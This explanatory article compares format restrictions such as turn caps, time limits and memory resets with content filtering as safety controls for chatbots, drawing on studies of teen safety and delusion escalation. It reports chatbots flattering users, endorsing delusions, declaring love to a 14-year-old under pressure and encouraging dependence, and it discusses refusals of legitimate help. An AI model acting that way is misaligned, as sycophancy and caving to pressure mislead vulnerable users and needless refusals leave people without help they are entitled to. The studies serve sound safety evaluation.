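# Restricting interaction format instead of content as a safety control for conversational AI

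## Format controls and content controls in a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on a large language model, a statistical system trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, cites surveys in which about half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, and 14% of adults used them for companionship or emotional support. Some users have come to serious harm, and companies and legislators have responded with format controls and content controls.

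Content filtering blocks, rewrites or refuses particular messages based on their content, either through a separate program or through the model's own training and instructions. A format restriction limits how people can use the chatbot, whatever the topic: how long a conversation runs, how many minutes a day the chatbot is available, whether the user can type freely, what character the chatbot adopts, and what it carries over from earlier conversations. Character.AI, a service built around invented characters, imposed a format restriction when it ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025. New York and California passed the first chatbot laws that year, and California's includes another format restriction, requiring reminders every three hours for minors to take a break.

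### The path of one message

Suppose a user types "I can't sleep again" forty messages into a chat. The application receives the message before the language model does, and it can count the turns so far (each message from either side is one turn) and the minutes of use that day. If the user has passed a turn cap or a daily time limit, the application doesn't send the message to the model. A structured mode applies earlier, before the user types anything. It replaces the empty text box with set steps, choices or tasks, such as the branches of a story or the stages of a breathing exercise.

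If the message passes, the product assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it writes a reply. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes the context as including the provider's instructions, the chat so far, the new message and two kinds of memories: details the user asked the chatbot to keep and details the product inferred from past chats. The instructions usually set the chatbot's persona, meaning its character, tone and claimed relationship with the user.

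The model stores nothing between turns. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* explains that each turn's input contains the whole earlier conversation. By the fortieth message, the model is therefore continuing a text with about twenty of its own replies, including any that went along with a strange belief early on. Anthropic reports that Claude has more trouble changing direction once a conversation has gone wrong, because it treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

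Persistent memory lets a chatbot carry information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process in ChatGPT that draws on many past chats to keep an up-to-date picture of the user for future chats. Turning memory off can take more than one step. When a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to chat history, OpenAI schedules the inferred details for deletion within 30 days, but the memories the user saved remain.

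The model then writes its reply. Its training is already a content control, since the developer has rewarded some kinds of answer over others. A classifier, a smaller model that looks for one kind of content, may then check the reply. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's classifiers automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training. Anthropic uses a classifier to scan Claude conversations for signs of suicide risk, and if it detects any, the user sees a banner with sources of human help. Finally, the interface displays the reply, and in very long sessions ChatGPT adds a suggestion to take a break.

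| Control | Where it acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | Before the message reaches the model | A count of messages |
| Daily time limit | Before the message reaches the model | Minutes of use by the account |
| Break reminder | In the interface | Time elapsed |
| Memory setting | When the product assembles the context | A switch |
| Structured mode | In the interface, before the user writes | The step the user has reached |
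| Persona rule | In instructions and training, sometimes in a check on the reply | What the reply expresses |
| Content filter | In training, instructions and classifiers | What the messages mean |

Most format restrictions in the table use a counter, a clock or a switch outside the model. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, argues for more controls of this kind, including a pause that stops new interaction without deleting the user's data. One advantage is that a user can't change a message count by arguing with the model or rephrasing a request, whereas either tactic can eventually get a request past a filter.

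### Emotional dependence and harmful escalation

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means feeling a need for it and distress when separated from it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured it on a five-point scale in a four-week randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI, which asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the questionnaire behind the scale, which treats dependence partly as an addiction, with self-deception and negative feelings among its signs. OpenAI looks in the chats themselves for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

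Dependence develops over weeks and many sessions, so no single transcript shows it. After a week of use, participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged only 1.45 out of 5 for dependence. Those who spent more time per day ended the month more dependent, but they chose how long to talk, so growing attachment may have caused the longer use. Time spent is also a rough proxy for dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that standard measures of AI dependence, particularly those based on time, poorly matched young adults' own accounts of it.

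In harmful escalation, a conversation grows more dangerous as it goes on, for example by reinforcing a delusion or suicidal thinking. This can all happen in one sitting. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, measured escalation directly. One language model played users with vulnerabilities such as psychosis, mania or depression in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another scored every chatbot reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. The scores rose as the conversations progressed, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. They also rose earlier and more sharply when the simulated user was seeking dependence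 on the chatbot, so escalation and dependence are not wholly separate harms.

### The case for restricting format

The main argument is that harm can build from messages that are each acceptable. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the posting histories of Reddit members, some of them regulars in communities about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences. Each simulated user talked with a language model for 34 turns. Delusion-related language increased over the conversations of users based on those regulars, but stayed stable or declined in a matched comparison group. The replies that contributed to the increase were mild. For example, a model might mention that some philosophers have proposed simulation theories, which would be acceptable in a seminar but is less so for someone who already suspects that the world is fake.

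Weilnhammer and colleagues saw the same thing with validation and reassurance, and concluded that filters which judge one response at a time largely miss this kind of harm. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that affirms suicidal thoughts through romantic metaphors, without any toxic language that a filter could detect. These simulations show that the mechanism exists, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, especially since Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed their simulated users to draw out failures.

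A time limit also needs no judgement about meaning, and such judgements are hard even for experts. When two clinicians rated the same chatbot reply for Weilnhammer and colleagues, their scores correlated at only 0.41. Clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. Filtering is harder still because the conversations it targets are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A time limit avoids this kind of error because it does not classify conversations.

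Based on the wider evidence, JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate design features rather than content. Its "design features" cover more than format and include sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. JCOTS suggests, as one option, exempting chatbots with structural limits, such as a three-hour cap on continuous use. It concedes that there is little population-level evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm, but recommends regulation because it considers waiting for better evidence the greater risk.

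### The case against

A time limit that applies regardless of content will also stop harmless and helpful conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Together, these groups make up at most 0.37% of weekly users, so a restriction on everyone would fall almost entirely on people in whom the company detects none of these problems.

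However, 0.15% of every hundred million users is still 150,000 people. The estimates also combine light and heavy users, while a limit of several hours would affect only the heavy users, among whom the rates may be much higher. The objection is strongest against tight limits that apply to everyone.

People can lose substantial benefits when a chatbot's format is restricted. In a survey that JCOTS cites, nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had used social skills they learned from the chatbot in their relationships with people. Without memory, a vegetarian has to mention their diet every time they ask for a recipe.

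Some format restrictions could weaken content controls. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one chat into later ones, so that a request that looks ordinary by itself gets a more cautious answer. With these notes and related training, safe responses improved by 39% in the company's tests of suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations. If a memory reset erased the notes, the model would treat the next warning sign as the first. OpenAI keeps the summaries separate from ordinary memory, so a reset can leave them in place, but whoever orders it has to know that both exist.

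Format limits can also act too late. Weilnhammer and colleagues ended every conversation after at most ten exchanges (a user message and its reply), so all the escalation they recorded happened within that span. In one cluster of conversations, the concerning behaviour appeared just after the first exchange and persisted. A cap short enough to prevent this would remove most of the chatbot's usefulness.

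Content controls can also judge a message in the context of the conversation. When Shimgekar and colleagues gave the models a running score of the user's delusion-related language, the upward trend reversed. Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one, and concern over the next five exchanges dropped by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, a modest but lasting effect. Newer models in their test were also generally safer than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. These results weaken the claim that content filtering can't address gradual harm. But unlike a turn counter, these controls require software to infer a user's mental state from private conversation, which Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge is close to handling health data.

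### Affection, forbidden topics and the mathematics tutor

Some rules are harder to classify. According to JCOTS, Google bars its chatbot from simulating human intimacy or expressing personal needs when the user is a minor. This is a format restriction because it governs the chatbot's persona, whatever the topic. But counting alone can't enforce it, since the system must judge whether "I missed you" expresses affection or is a line from a short story the user requested. A ban on simulated affection therefore makes the same kinds of mistakes as a content filter.

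*SAFE-Teen* (2026) measured how often 18 chatbots failed in adolescent mental health conversations, with and without added instructions. On its criteria for AI identity and relational safety, which cover more than affection, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 25.3% of the time with no added instructions and 2.4% with a prompt that took account of teenage users. Gemini 3.6 Flash's failure rate fell from 70.0% to 25.0%. Written instructions greatly reduced failures, but some models still failed more often than would be acceptable for a timer.

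A ban on one topic, such as gambling, is content filtering, even when it is a permanent part of the product and applies to every user. A format restriction would still apply if the conversation moved to another subject, whereas a gambling ban would let the user talk all night about football with the same affectionate persona. Companies often combine the two kinds of control. Character.AI's accounts for minors, for example, have no open-ended chat and also use strict classifiers for sexual and violent material.

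A tutor that answers only mathematics questions may use content filtering or a structured mode, depending on how the developer built it. An ordinary chatbot instructed to refuse everything else uses content filtering, because the user can still type anything and the limit holds only as long as the model recognises and declines off-topic requests. A tutor that presents a problem, accepts a number and offers a choice of hints uses a structured mode.

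The difference matters because a dry subject does not by itself protect users. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, some participants were given only non-personal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Among them, longer daily use was associated with a larger increase in emotional dependence than among participants who could talk about anything. The effect was small, and the trial set daily topics without restricting the chatbot to them. But JCOTS also cites a six-month study in which conversations that began as practical tasks often became intimate. A tutoring chatbot with an open text box has to refuse each time this starts to happen, whereas one that accepts only numbers gives the user no way to start an intimate conversation.

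## What content filtering catches and misses

If a chatbot has an open text box, its developer depends on content controls to handle whatever the user types. Large products usually combine several.

Training changes the model itself, and since early 2023 OpenAI has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, respond with empathy and suggest help. With GPT-5, the company introduced "safe completions", a training method that teaches the model to give as much help as it safely can, which can mean a general answer without the dangerous details instead of a flat refusal.

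Developers might use system instructions to tell a chatbot that the user is 15 and that it must not act as a romantic partner. They can rewrite these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, but the instructions work only as well as the model follows them.

A separate classifier usually compares a prompt or reply with a list of harm categories, and a match triggers a block or refusal, according to *CR4T* (2026), a paper on chatbot safety for adolescents. For sensitive domains, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI also publishes teen-safety policies that other developers can use with their own classifiers. But most classifiers still judge a single prompt, a single reply or one prompt-reply pair, according to *SaplingGuard* (2026), which proposes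 a filter that also considers a teenager's profile.

Crisis referral adds information to a reply instead of removing content. When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT points them to the 988 hotline in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom or an international directory elsewhere. The effect depends on what the person does next. Platformer, a technology news site, has pointed out that users can easily ignore both hotline messages and suggestions to take a break.

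### Missed harm and false alarms

All of these controls can miss harmful messages, and they can also block or interrupt harmless ones. A classifier typically gives each message a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the product acts. In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier had underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting its thresholds. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless messages. OpenAI accepted this tradeoff in cybersecurity, where its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than before but cause some friction for legitimate users.

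A hypothetical classifier illustrates OpenAI's comparison with screening for a rare disease. Suppose it looks for the 0.15% of weekly users who, by the company's estimate, show explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that it detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented). Among 100,000 users, 150 show the indicators, and the classifier flags 135 of them. It also flags about 999 of the other 99,850, so only about 12% of its 1,134 flags are correct.

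If *p* is the share of users with the problem, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies this formula to 100,000 users under different assumptions.

| Case | Users with the problem | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 150 | 135 | 15 | 999 | 12% |
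| Better classifier: detects 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 150 | 135 | 15 | 100 | 57% |
| Stricter threshold: detects 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 150 | 90 | 60 | 100 | 47% |
| First classifier, higher-risk group | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 950 | 83% |

A stricter threshold removes about 900 false alarms but misses four times as many people at risk. Most alarms in the last row are correct because the problem is more common there, though the classifier is no better than in the first row. Judging single messages is harder than judging users. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking in only 0.05% of messages, and at that rate about 4% of the first classifier's alarms would be correct.

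Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only displays a hotline number, a novelist writing a suicide scene loses a few seconds. If it ends the conversation, about 999 people are cut off so that the product can intervene with 135.

### What an instruction changed for simulated teenagers

*SAFE-Teen*, an evaluation by the testing company Vals AI and Stanford University, shows how much a developer can achieve with an instruction alone. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios in which someone aged 13 to 17 talks to a chatbot about an urgent danger, a health question or a relationship. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. At certain points, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as agreeing or refusing to talk to a parent. This produced 983 versions of the scenarios and 32,555 conversations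 across 18 chatbots.

In about half of these, the chatbot had no added instructions. In the rest, it received a "teen-aware" prompt based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. The prompt gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to explain that it was not human, encourage support from trusted people, avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence, and direct anyone in immediate danger to emergency help. The prompt included a persona rule but no limit on length, time, memory or free typing. Another language model scored the replies on 22 criteria.

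| What the chatbot failed at | Failure rate without the prompt | Failure rate with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| AI identity and relational safety | 51.8% | 14.3% |
| – emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| – romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Medical and therapeutic boundaries | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Acute harm and safeguarding | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| – refusing to assist dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
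| – responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| – checking intent and injury after self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

These are worst-case rates, because a chatbot was counted as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any copy of the conversation. The 43.3% is therefore not the chance that a given conversation goes wrong. Without the prompt, the failure rate was 19.9% for teenagers who accepted outside help and 23.7% for those who declined it.

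The prompt reduced failures for every chatbot, but overall failure rates still ranged from 7.5% for one configuration of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The prompt worked best on conduct that it explicitly discouraged, such as romantic roleplay. It did much less to stop chatbots from diagnosing. Even with the prompt, they failed the mental health diagnosis criterion 60% of the time and the medical diagnosis criterion 66% of the time.

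The improvement on emotional dependence is also smaller than it looks, because many replies moved only from "fail" to "partial". To pass, the chatbot must avoid encouraging dependence and also help to reduce it. With the prompt, partial ratings rose from 42% to 67%, and full passes rose from about 4% to 18%. The criterion on indirect suicide risk had no partial rating, so a half-adequate reply could not count as progress. This can't explain the whole difference in improvement between the two criteria, since the romantic boundary criterion also had only pass and fail, and its failures still dropped sharply.

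Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they write before replying, which gives some idea of why they missed risks. In the opening turn, this reasoning mentioned 30% of the details that clinicians had flagged as warning signs without connecting them to any danger. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, and still failed 58% of the time when it recognised the risk but did not plan every step that the criterion required. When it recognised the risk and planned every step, 14% of replies failed, although some of those cases may have been easier.

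#### When the teenager pushed back

In some copies, the teenager responded to a refusal with emotional pressure. Without the teen-aware prompt, this raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for mental health diagnosis and 9.7 for medication advice. With the prompt, the increases were 4.0, 9.9 and 7.7 points, so the prompt gave little protection when a teenager pressed for a diagnosis.

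In one transcript, a 14-year-old who had talked to GPT-5.6 Luna every night for about ten months asked it to say "I love you". The chatbot refused several times, explaining that it had no feelings, then agreed to say the words as part of a pretence. Some messages later, it typed them without qualification. In another, Claude Sonnet 5.5 began by telling a 16-year-old that nobody could diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder from a chat, and ended by calling it likely. Neither chatbot had the teen-aware prompt in these conversations. Each concession was small, and the teenagers were asking for comfort or a straight answer rather than trying to defeat a filter.

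When a teenager turned down outside support, the chatbot's failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt, but by only 1.6 points with it. A plain instruction thus removed most of the chatbot's tendency to become the only confidant of a teenager who had rejected everyone else.

#### How far the result reaches

SAFE-Teen used simulated users, who may not behave like real ones, and no teenagers checked whether the simulated users' replies sounded like them. The automated judge agreed with the majority of clinicians in 91% of cases, but most of those cases concerned only whether a criterion applied. On the quality of the replies being judged, agreement was moderate (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and the clinicians disagreed with each other about when asking about risk might introduce new worries. The researchers also had to approximate the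 companies' teen prompts because many are secret.

Even so, the difference between 54% and 15% is large, so anyone who proposes a persona limit or a time limit to reduce dependence-promoting replies should have to show that it improves on a well-instructed chatbot. Instructions are easy to add, and companies already use them. OpenAI's version for teenagers, introduced in August 2026, combines both approaches. According to *OpenAI boosts mental health safeguards for teens* in Becker's Behavioral Health, the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, and the product also reminds teenagers to take breaks.

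The case for a format restriction is stronger, in a limited sense, where the instruction failed. A timer can't recognise indirect signs of suicide risk any better than the chatbots did, but it can reduce the time a teenager spends with a chatbot that misses them. SAFE-Teen scored replies, not their effects on people, so it leaves open whether better instructions would make real teenagers less dependent on a chatbot. A teenager who has talked to one every night for ten months might continue even if its tone changed.

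### Safeguards in long conversations

SAFE-Teen's conversations ended after at most 20 exchanges. In longer conversations, ChatGPT can point to a hotline at first but eventually break its own rules, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. The company explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It did not say how often this happens or after how many messages.

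OpenAI has since reported mostly improvements. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it reported that training ChatGPT to use context better had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in those involving harm to others. This fits Shimgekar and colleagues' finding that added context can reverse a harmful trend. But a 50% improvement is possible only if the earlier rate of safe responses was no higher than two-thirds, so the October and May results probably come from tests of very different difficulty, and they can't be treated as a single trend.

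New models are not always safer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update, gives the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies when simulated users pressured the models in extended conversations. On self-harm, this share was 81.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, but only 90.1% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of replies that broke the policies thus tripled between the last two models, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI saw no such increase in experiments with live traffic and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Anyone who relies on a model's behaviour in long conversations therefore has to check it again after each update, whereas a turn cap stays the same when the company replaces the model.

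The offline scores overstate the everyday risk. OpenAI has described its offline tests as close to a worst case, typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. For ordinary traffic, it forecast that about 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break its rules on mental health. But this average, like OpenAI's prevalence estimates, can stay low even if the few people in very long, distressed conversations fare badly.

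The latest tests focus on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger usually isn't clear from any single message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on all of these tests. These gains further weaken the claim that content controls can't address gradual harm.

It is also unclear how much of the problem is due to length. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots' failures became more likely as simulated users grew more emotional. But every user began with mild confusion, moved on to blame and then to direct challenges, and ended by disowning responsibility, so emotion rose with the length of the conversation. A late failure could result from the number of turns or from the hostility of the last few. If hostility is the cause, a turn cap would do little to prevent failures when a user opens a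 new chat while still angry.

### Refusals that do harm

*Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), which draws on interviews with child-safety experts, concludes that refusing can cause harm instead of preventing it, although benchmarks often treat refusal as the safe response. The experts also criticised replies that did offer help, many of which they found too long for young readers. One expert noted that a child who does not realise that a relationship is inappropriate would not call a number labelled "national sexual assault", because the name implies violence. The same expert warned that telling children that school staff must report abuse is accurate but could scare them out of seeking help. Both replies would pass a check for a suitable referral.

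*CR4T* similarly argues that refusals in emotionally sensitive conversations may suppress teenagers' attempts to get help. It proposes a filter that rewrites an unsafe reply into a suitable one instead of blocking it. Deng and colleagues point out that safety-oriented models often give rigid refusals that offer little emotional support, while models built for empathy may go along with a user's harmful reasoning.

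A refusal does more harm when the person has nowhere else to ask. Many of the LGBTQ+ participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) used chatbots for health and relationship advice because they believed other sources offered no comparable support. Many hesitated to ask online communities because their questions were so sensitive. The paper recommends chatbots that seem less human and do more to connect users with outside resources, rather than keeping these users away from chatbots. This approach restricts the chatbot's persona but not the topics users can discuss.

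This evidence shows how refusals go wrong, but not how often chatbots refuse teenagers' legitimate questions. SAFE-Teen does not measure this either. One of its criteria would fail a chatbot that ignored an urgent sexual health need, but none counts refusals of harmless requests in general. Some of the improvement from the teen-aware prompt may therefore have come with needless refusals that the published scores would not show.

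A developer can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors, refused fewer harmless ones, and added fewer judgmental caveats. Similarly, in the second row of the worked example, a better classifier lowers false alarms while detection stays the same. However, OpenAI's separate tests for users under 18 measure whether the model follows its safety standards for teenagers, not whether it answers their harmless questions.

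## Limiting the length of a conversation

A turn cap ends a chat after a fixed number of messages, so the model no longer builds on its own earlier replies. Suppose someone spends 40 messages trying to persuade a chatbot that the neighbours send signals through the radiator, and the chatbot often agrees. With a cap of 40, the user has to open a new chat to continue, where the model receives only the developer's instructions, any stored memories and the new message.

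A cap on conversation length doesn't change the model, so it can't improve the reply to the first message of a chat. It can only prevent the additional harm that builds up as a conversation gets longer. The user still remembers the earlier chat and can bring up the same subject in a new one.

### Ways to shorten the history

A hard cap blocks further messages and offers an empty chat. It is the simplest kind of limit and the easiest to check, but it interrupts a harmless coding session as readily as a delusional conversation, and it can cut someone off in a crisis.

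A product can instead open the new chat with a summary of the old one, so that the user doesn't have to start over. How much of the old chat carries over then depends on how the summary is worded. "The user is worried about noises from the radiator" leaves the model free to respond sensibly, whereas "the user has discovered the neighbours' signals" brings the delusion into the new chat as fact.

A sliding window drops the oldest messages while the chat continues. Users may not notice it, but it keeps the most recent messages, which are likely to be the worst ones in an escalating chat.

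Some models can also end a chat themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models this ability for extreme cases of persistent abuse and instructed them not to use it when someone may be at risk of self-harm or of hurting others. The user can open a new chat immediately. This is a content control because the meaning of the messages triggers it, although it also resets the conversation.

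### Microsoft's caps on Bing

The best-known limits on the number of exchanges date from February 2023, when Microsoft was testing a chat mode in its Bing search engine. In long sessions, the chatbot had argued with testers and had told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. The company limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context at the end of each session. It expected little inconvenience, because most people found their answer within five exchanges and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

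Users who liked the longer chats objected, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six exchanges per session and 60 per day. By June the limits were 30 and 300. Microsoft kept changing the model during those months and let users choose its tone, so nobody can tell from this episode how much the caps alone achieved. A tight cap would also disrupt a search engine less than a companion app, since five exchanges are enough to find a restaurant.

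### How a longer history changed the replies

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations to test the effect of conversation history. They took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had clearly shown at least one of 16 behaviours. Most of these behaviours were harmful, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love, but two, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, were protective.

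The researchers gave each model a transcript excerpt ending with one of the user's messages and asked for the next reply, which another model scored. They then moved on to the user's next message, but kept the original chatbot's reply in the transcript instead of the new one. Each reply was therefore a separate test on a fixed history.

One study tested the effect of length by adding up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt. The test covered only GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026 that OpenAI has since replaced. In conversations where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with no added history and in 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added.

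A longer history also contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. To separate the two effects, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression that included the number of added messages and the share of earlier chatbot replies that showed the behaviour. The table gives the effect of the added messages for each category.

| Behaviour of GPT-5.4 | Rate with no added history | Change per 100 added messages |
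|---|---|---|
| Relationship (affection, romance, claims of a unique bond) | 11.1% | about +6 points |
| Delusional (endorsing delusions, claiming sentience) | 15.6% | about +4 points |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | 63.2% | about −4 points |
| Sycophancy | about 21% | no detectable effect |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | under 1% | no detectable effect |

In the regression, conversation length had no detectable effect on sycophancy beyond that of earlier sycophantic replies. This result is consistent with the idea that long chats go wrong because the model builds on its past agreement, since the regression already accounted for those replies.

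### Estimating the gain from a cap

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a cap might achieve. Suppose a developer caps chats at 100 messages, and a user splits what would have been a 400-message conversation into four chats. The average reply then has 50 messages of history before it instead of 200. If the effect of length is linear, the cap reduces the average effect by 1.5 times the effect per 100 messages.

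More generally, if the effect is *b* points per 100 messages and a conversation that would have had *L* messages is capped at *C*, the average gain is *b*(*L* − *C*)/200 points.

| Behaviour | One chat of 400 messages | Four chats of 100 messages | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 23.1% | 14.1% | 9 points |
| Delusional | 23.6% | 17.6% | 6 points |
| Discouraging harm | 55.2% | 61.2% | 6 points |
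| Sycophancy, facilitating harm | unchanged | unchanged | none |

In a conversation like those in the delusional excerpts, GPT-5.4 would give about 35 delusional replies out of 200 instead of 47. That is a real improvement, but about three-quarters of the delusional replies would remain. The choice of model matters far more. On the same excerpts with no added history, the rate of delusional behaviour ranged from 11.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini to about 70% for Grok 4.20.

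The estimate may also be wrong, partly because all 18 users had come to harm and the researchers deliberately chose excerpts in which the original chatbot showed the behaviours they wanted to study. A cap might bring no benefit in a long chat about tax returns. The self-harm result rests on 40 excerpts from six people. The 41.1% comes only from conversations with at least 350 earlier messages, while the 30.0% also includes excerpts from shorter ones, so part of the rise may reflect which conversations became long. Moore and colleagues published curves that keep the set of excerpts constant for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

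The effect may not be linear either. If most of the deterioration happens in the first 20 messages, a cap of 100 messages would come too late to prevent it. The early escalation that Weilnhammer and colleagues recorded makes this plausible. If replies start to deteriorate only after 200 messages, a cap of 200 would work as well as one of 100 and interrupt fewer people.

Scoring replies one at a time creates errors in both directions. GPT-5.4 had to continue from another chatbot's declarations of love and cosmic destiny, which its own replies might never have led to, so the test may exaggerate the harm of a long history. A chatbot that urges someone to get help and then asks a follow-up question may also count as failing on the second reply. But in a live chat, a bad reply affects what the user writes next, so small differences can compound. Starting a new chat also removes the earlier bad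 replies, whose influence the regression measures separately from length. For both reasons, the true gain could be larger than the estimate.

### Length against content

All the messages the researchers added came from conversations in which a user was developing a delusion, so a longer history in DelusionEval also contains more of the user's delusion. Their regression accounts for what the chatbot had said before, but not for what the user had said.

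Other experiments have varied length and content separately. *The Behavioral Ratchet* (Prasad, 2026) found that a conversation's content affects sycophancy much more than its length, a result also cited in *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026). Prasad built artificial conversations that filled between 0% and 100% of the context of six models. At the end of each conversation, the user stated something false or debatable and asked the model to confirm it. Before that, the model had agreed with the user in some conversations, corrected the user in others, and discussed neutral subjects such as cooking and travel in the rest.

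The table shows how often each model gave a sycophantic answer.

| Model | Empty context | Full context | After agreement | After neutral chat | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3N | 27.7% | 38.4% | 41.2% | 36.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 13.1% | 21.2% | 25.3% | 23.1% | 15.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 19.0% | 22.7% | 27.9% | 26.6% | 13.6% |
| Mistral 24B | 3.0% | 4.9% | 5.6% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
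| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7.4% | 5.5% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 4.6% | 8.0% | 10.2% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

Length mattered most for the smallest models. Prasad describes sycophancy in the larger models as flat, although Qwen 72B's rate rose from 4.6% to 8.0%. Content mattered for every model, with 1.6 to 2.7 times as much sycophancy after agreement as after corrections. The Qwen 7B results also support the worry about linearity, because sycophancy jumped after only a little neutral conversation. A cap would have to be extremely short to prevent that.

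The results also suggest that a cap could backfire. In five of the six models, sycophancy was lower after a history of corrections than with an empty context, so restarting a conversation in which a chatbot has repeatedly disagreed with the user could make it more sycophantic. Corrections can also work without a reset. When Prasad inserted them into conversations that filled half the context, one was enough to change the behaviour of the larger models, while the small ones needed five to ten.

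These were artificial conversations built from a few repeated templates, and confirming a false fact is very different from endorsing a delusion. The models were also small or old by current standards. But newer work has found similar results. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) added 32,000 tokens (word fragments, roughly 24,000 words) of neutral analytical conversation to the context of 14 models, and inappropriate agreement fell by an average of 1.45 percentage points. By contrast, conversations with personal material increased agreement in 13 of the 14 models, by up to 10.5 points, compared with conversations about science and technology. The experiment tested only one length of neutral conversation, so a much longer one might still have an effect.

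Eliav gave models up to 512,000 tokens of text about a fictional universe and found that they agreed with false premises at most 8.3% of the time. The models began refusing to answer instead when the text neared the limit of what they could read. This study tested long documents rather than conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used context from 38 real users and found that it tended to make models more agreeable, although the effect varied by model.

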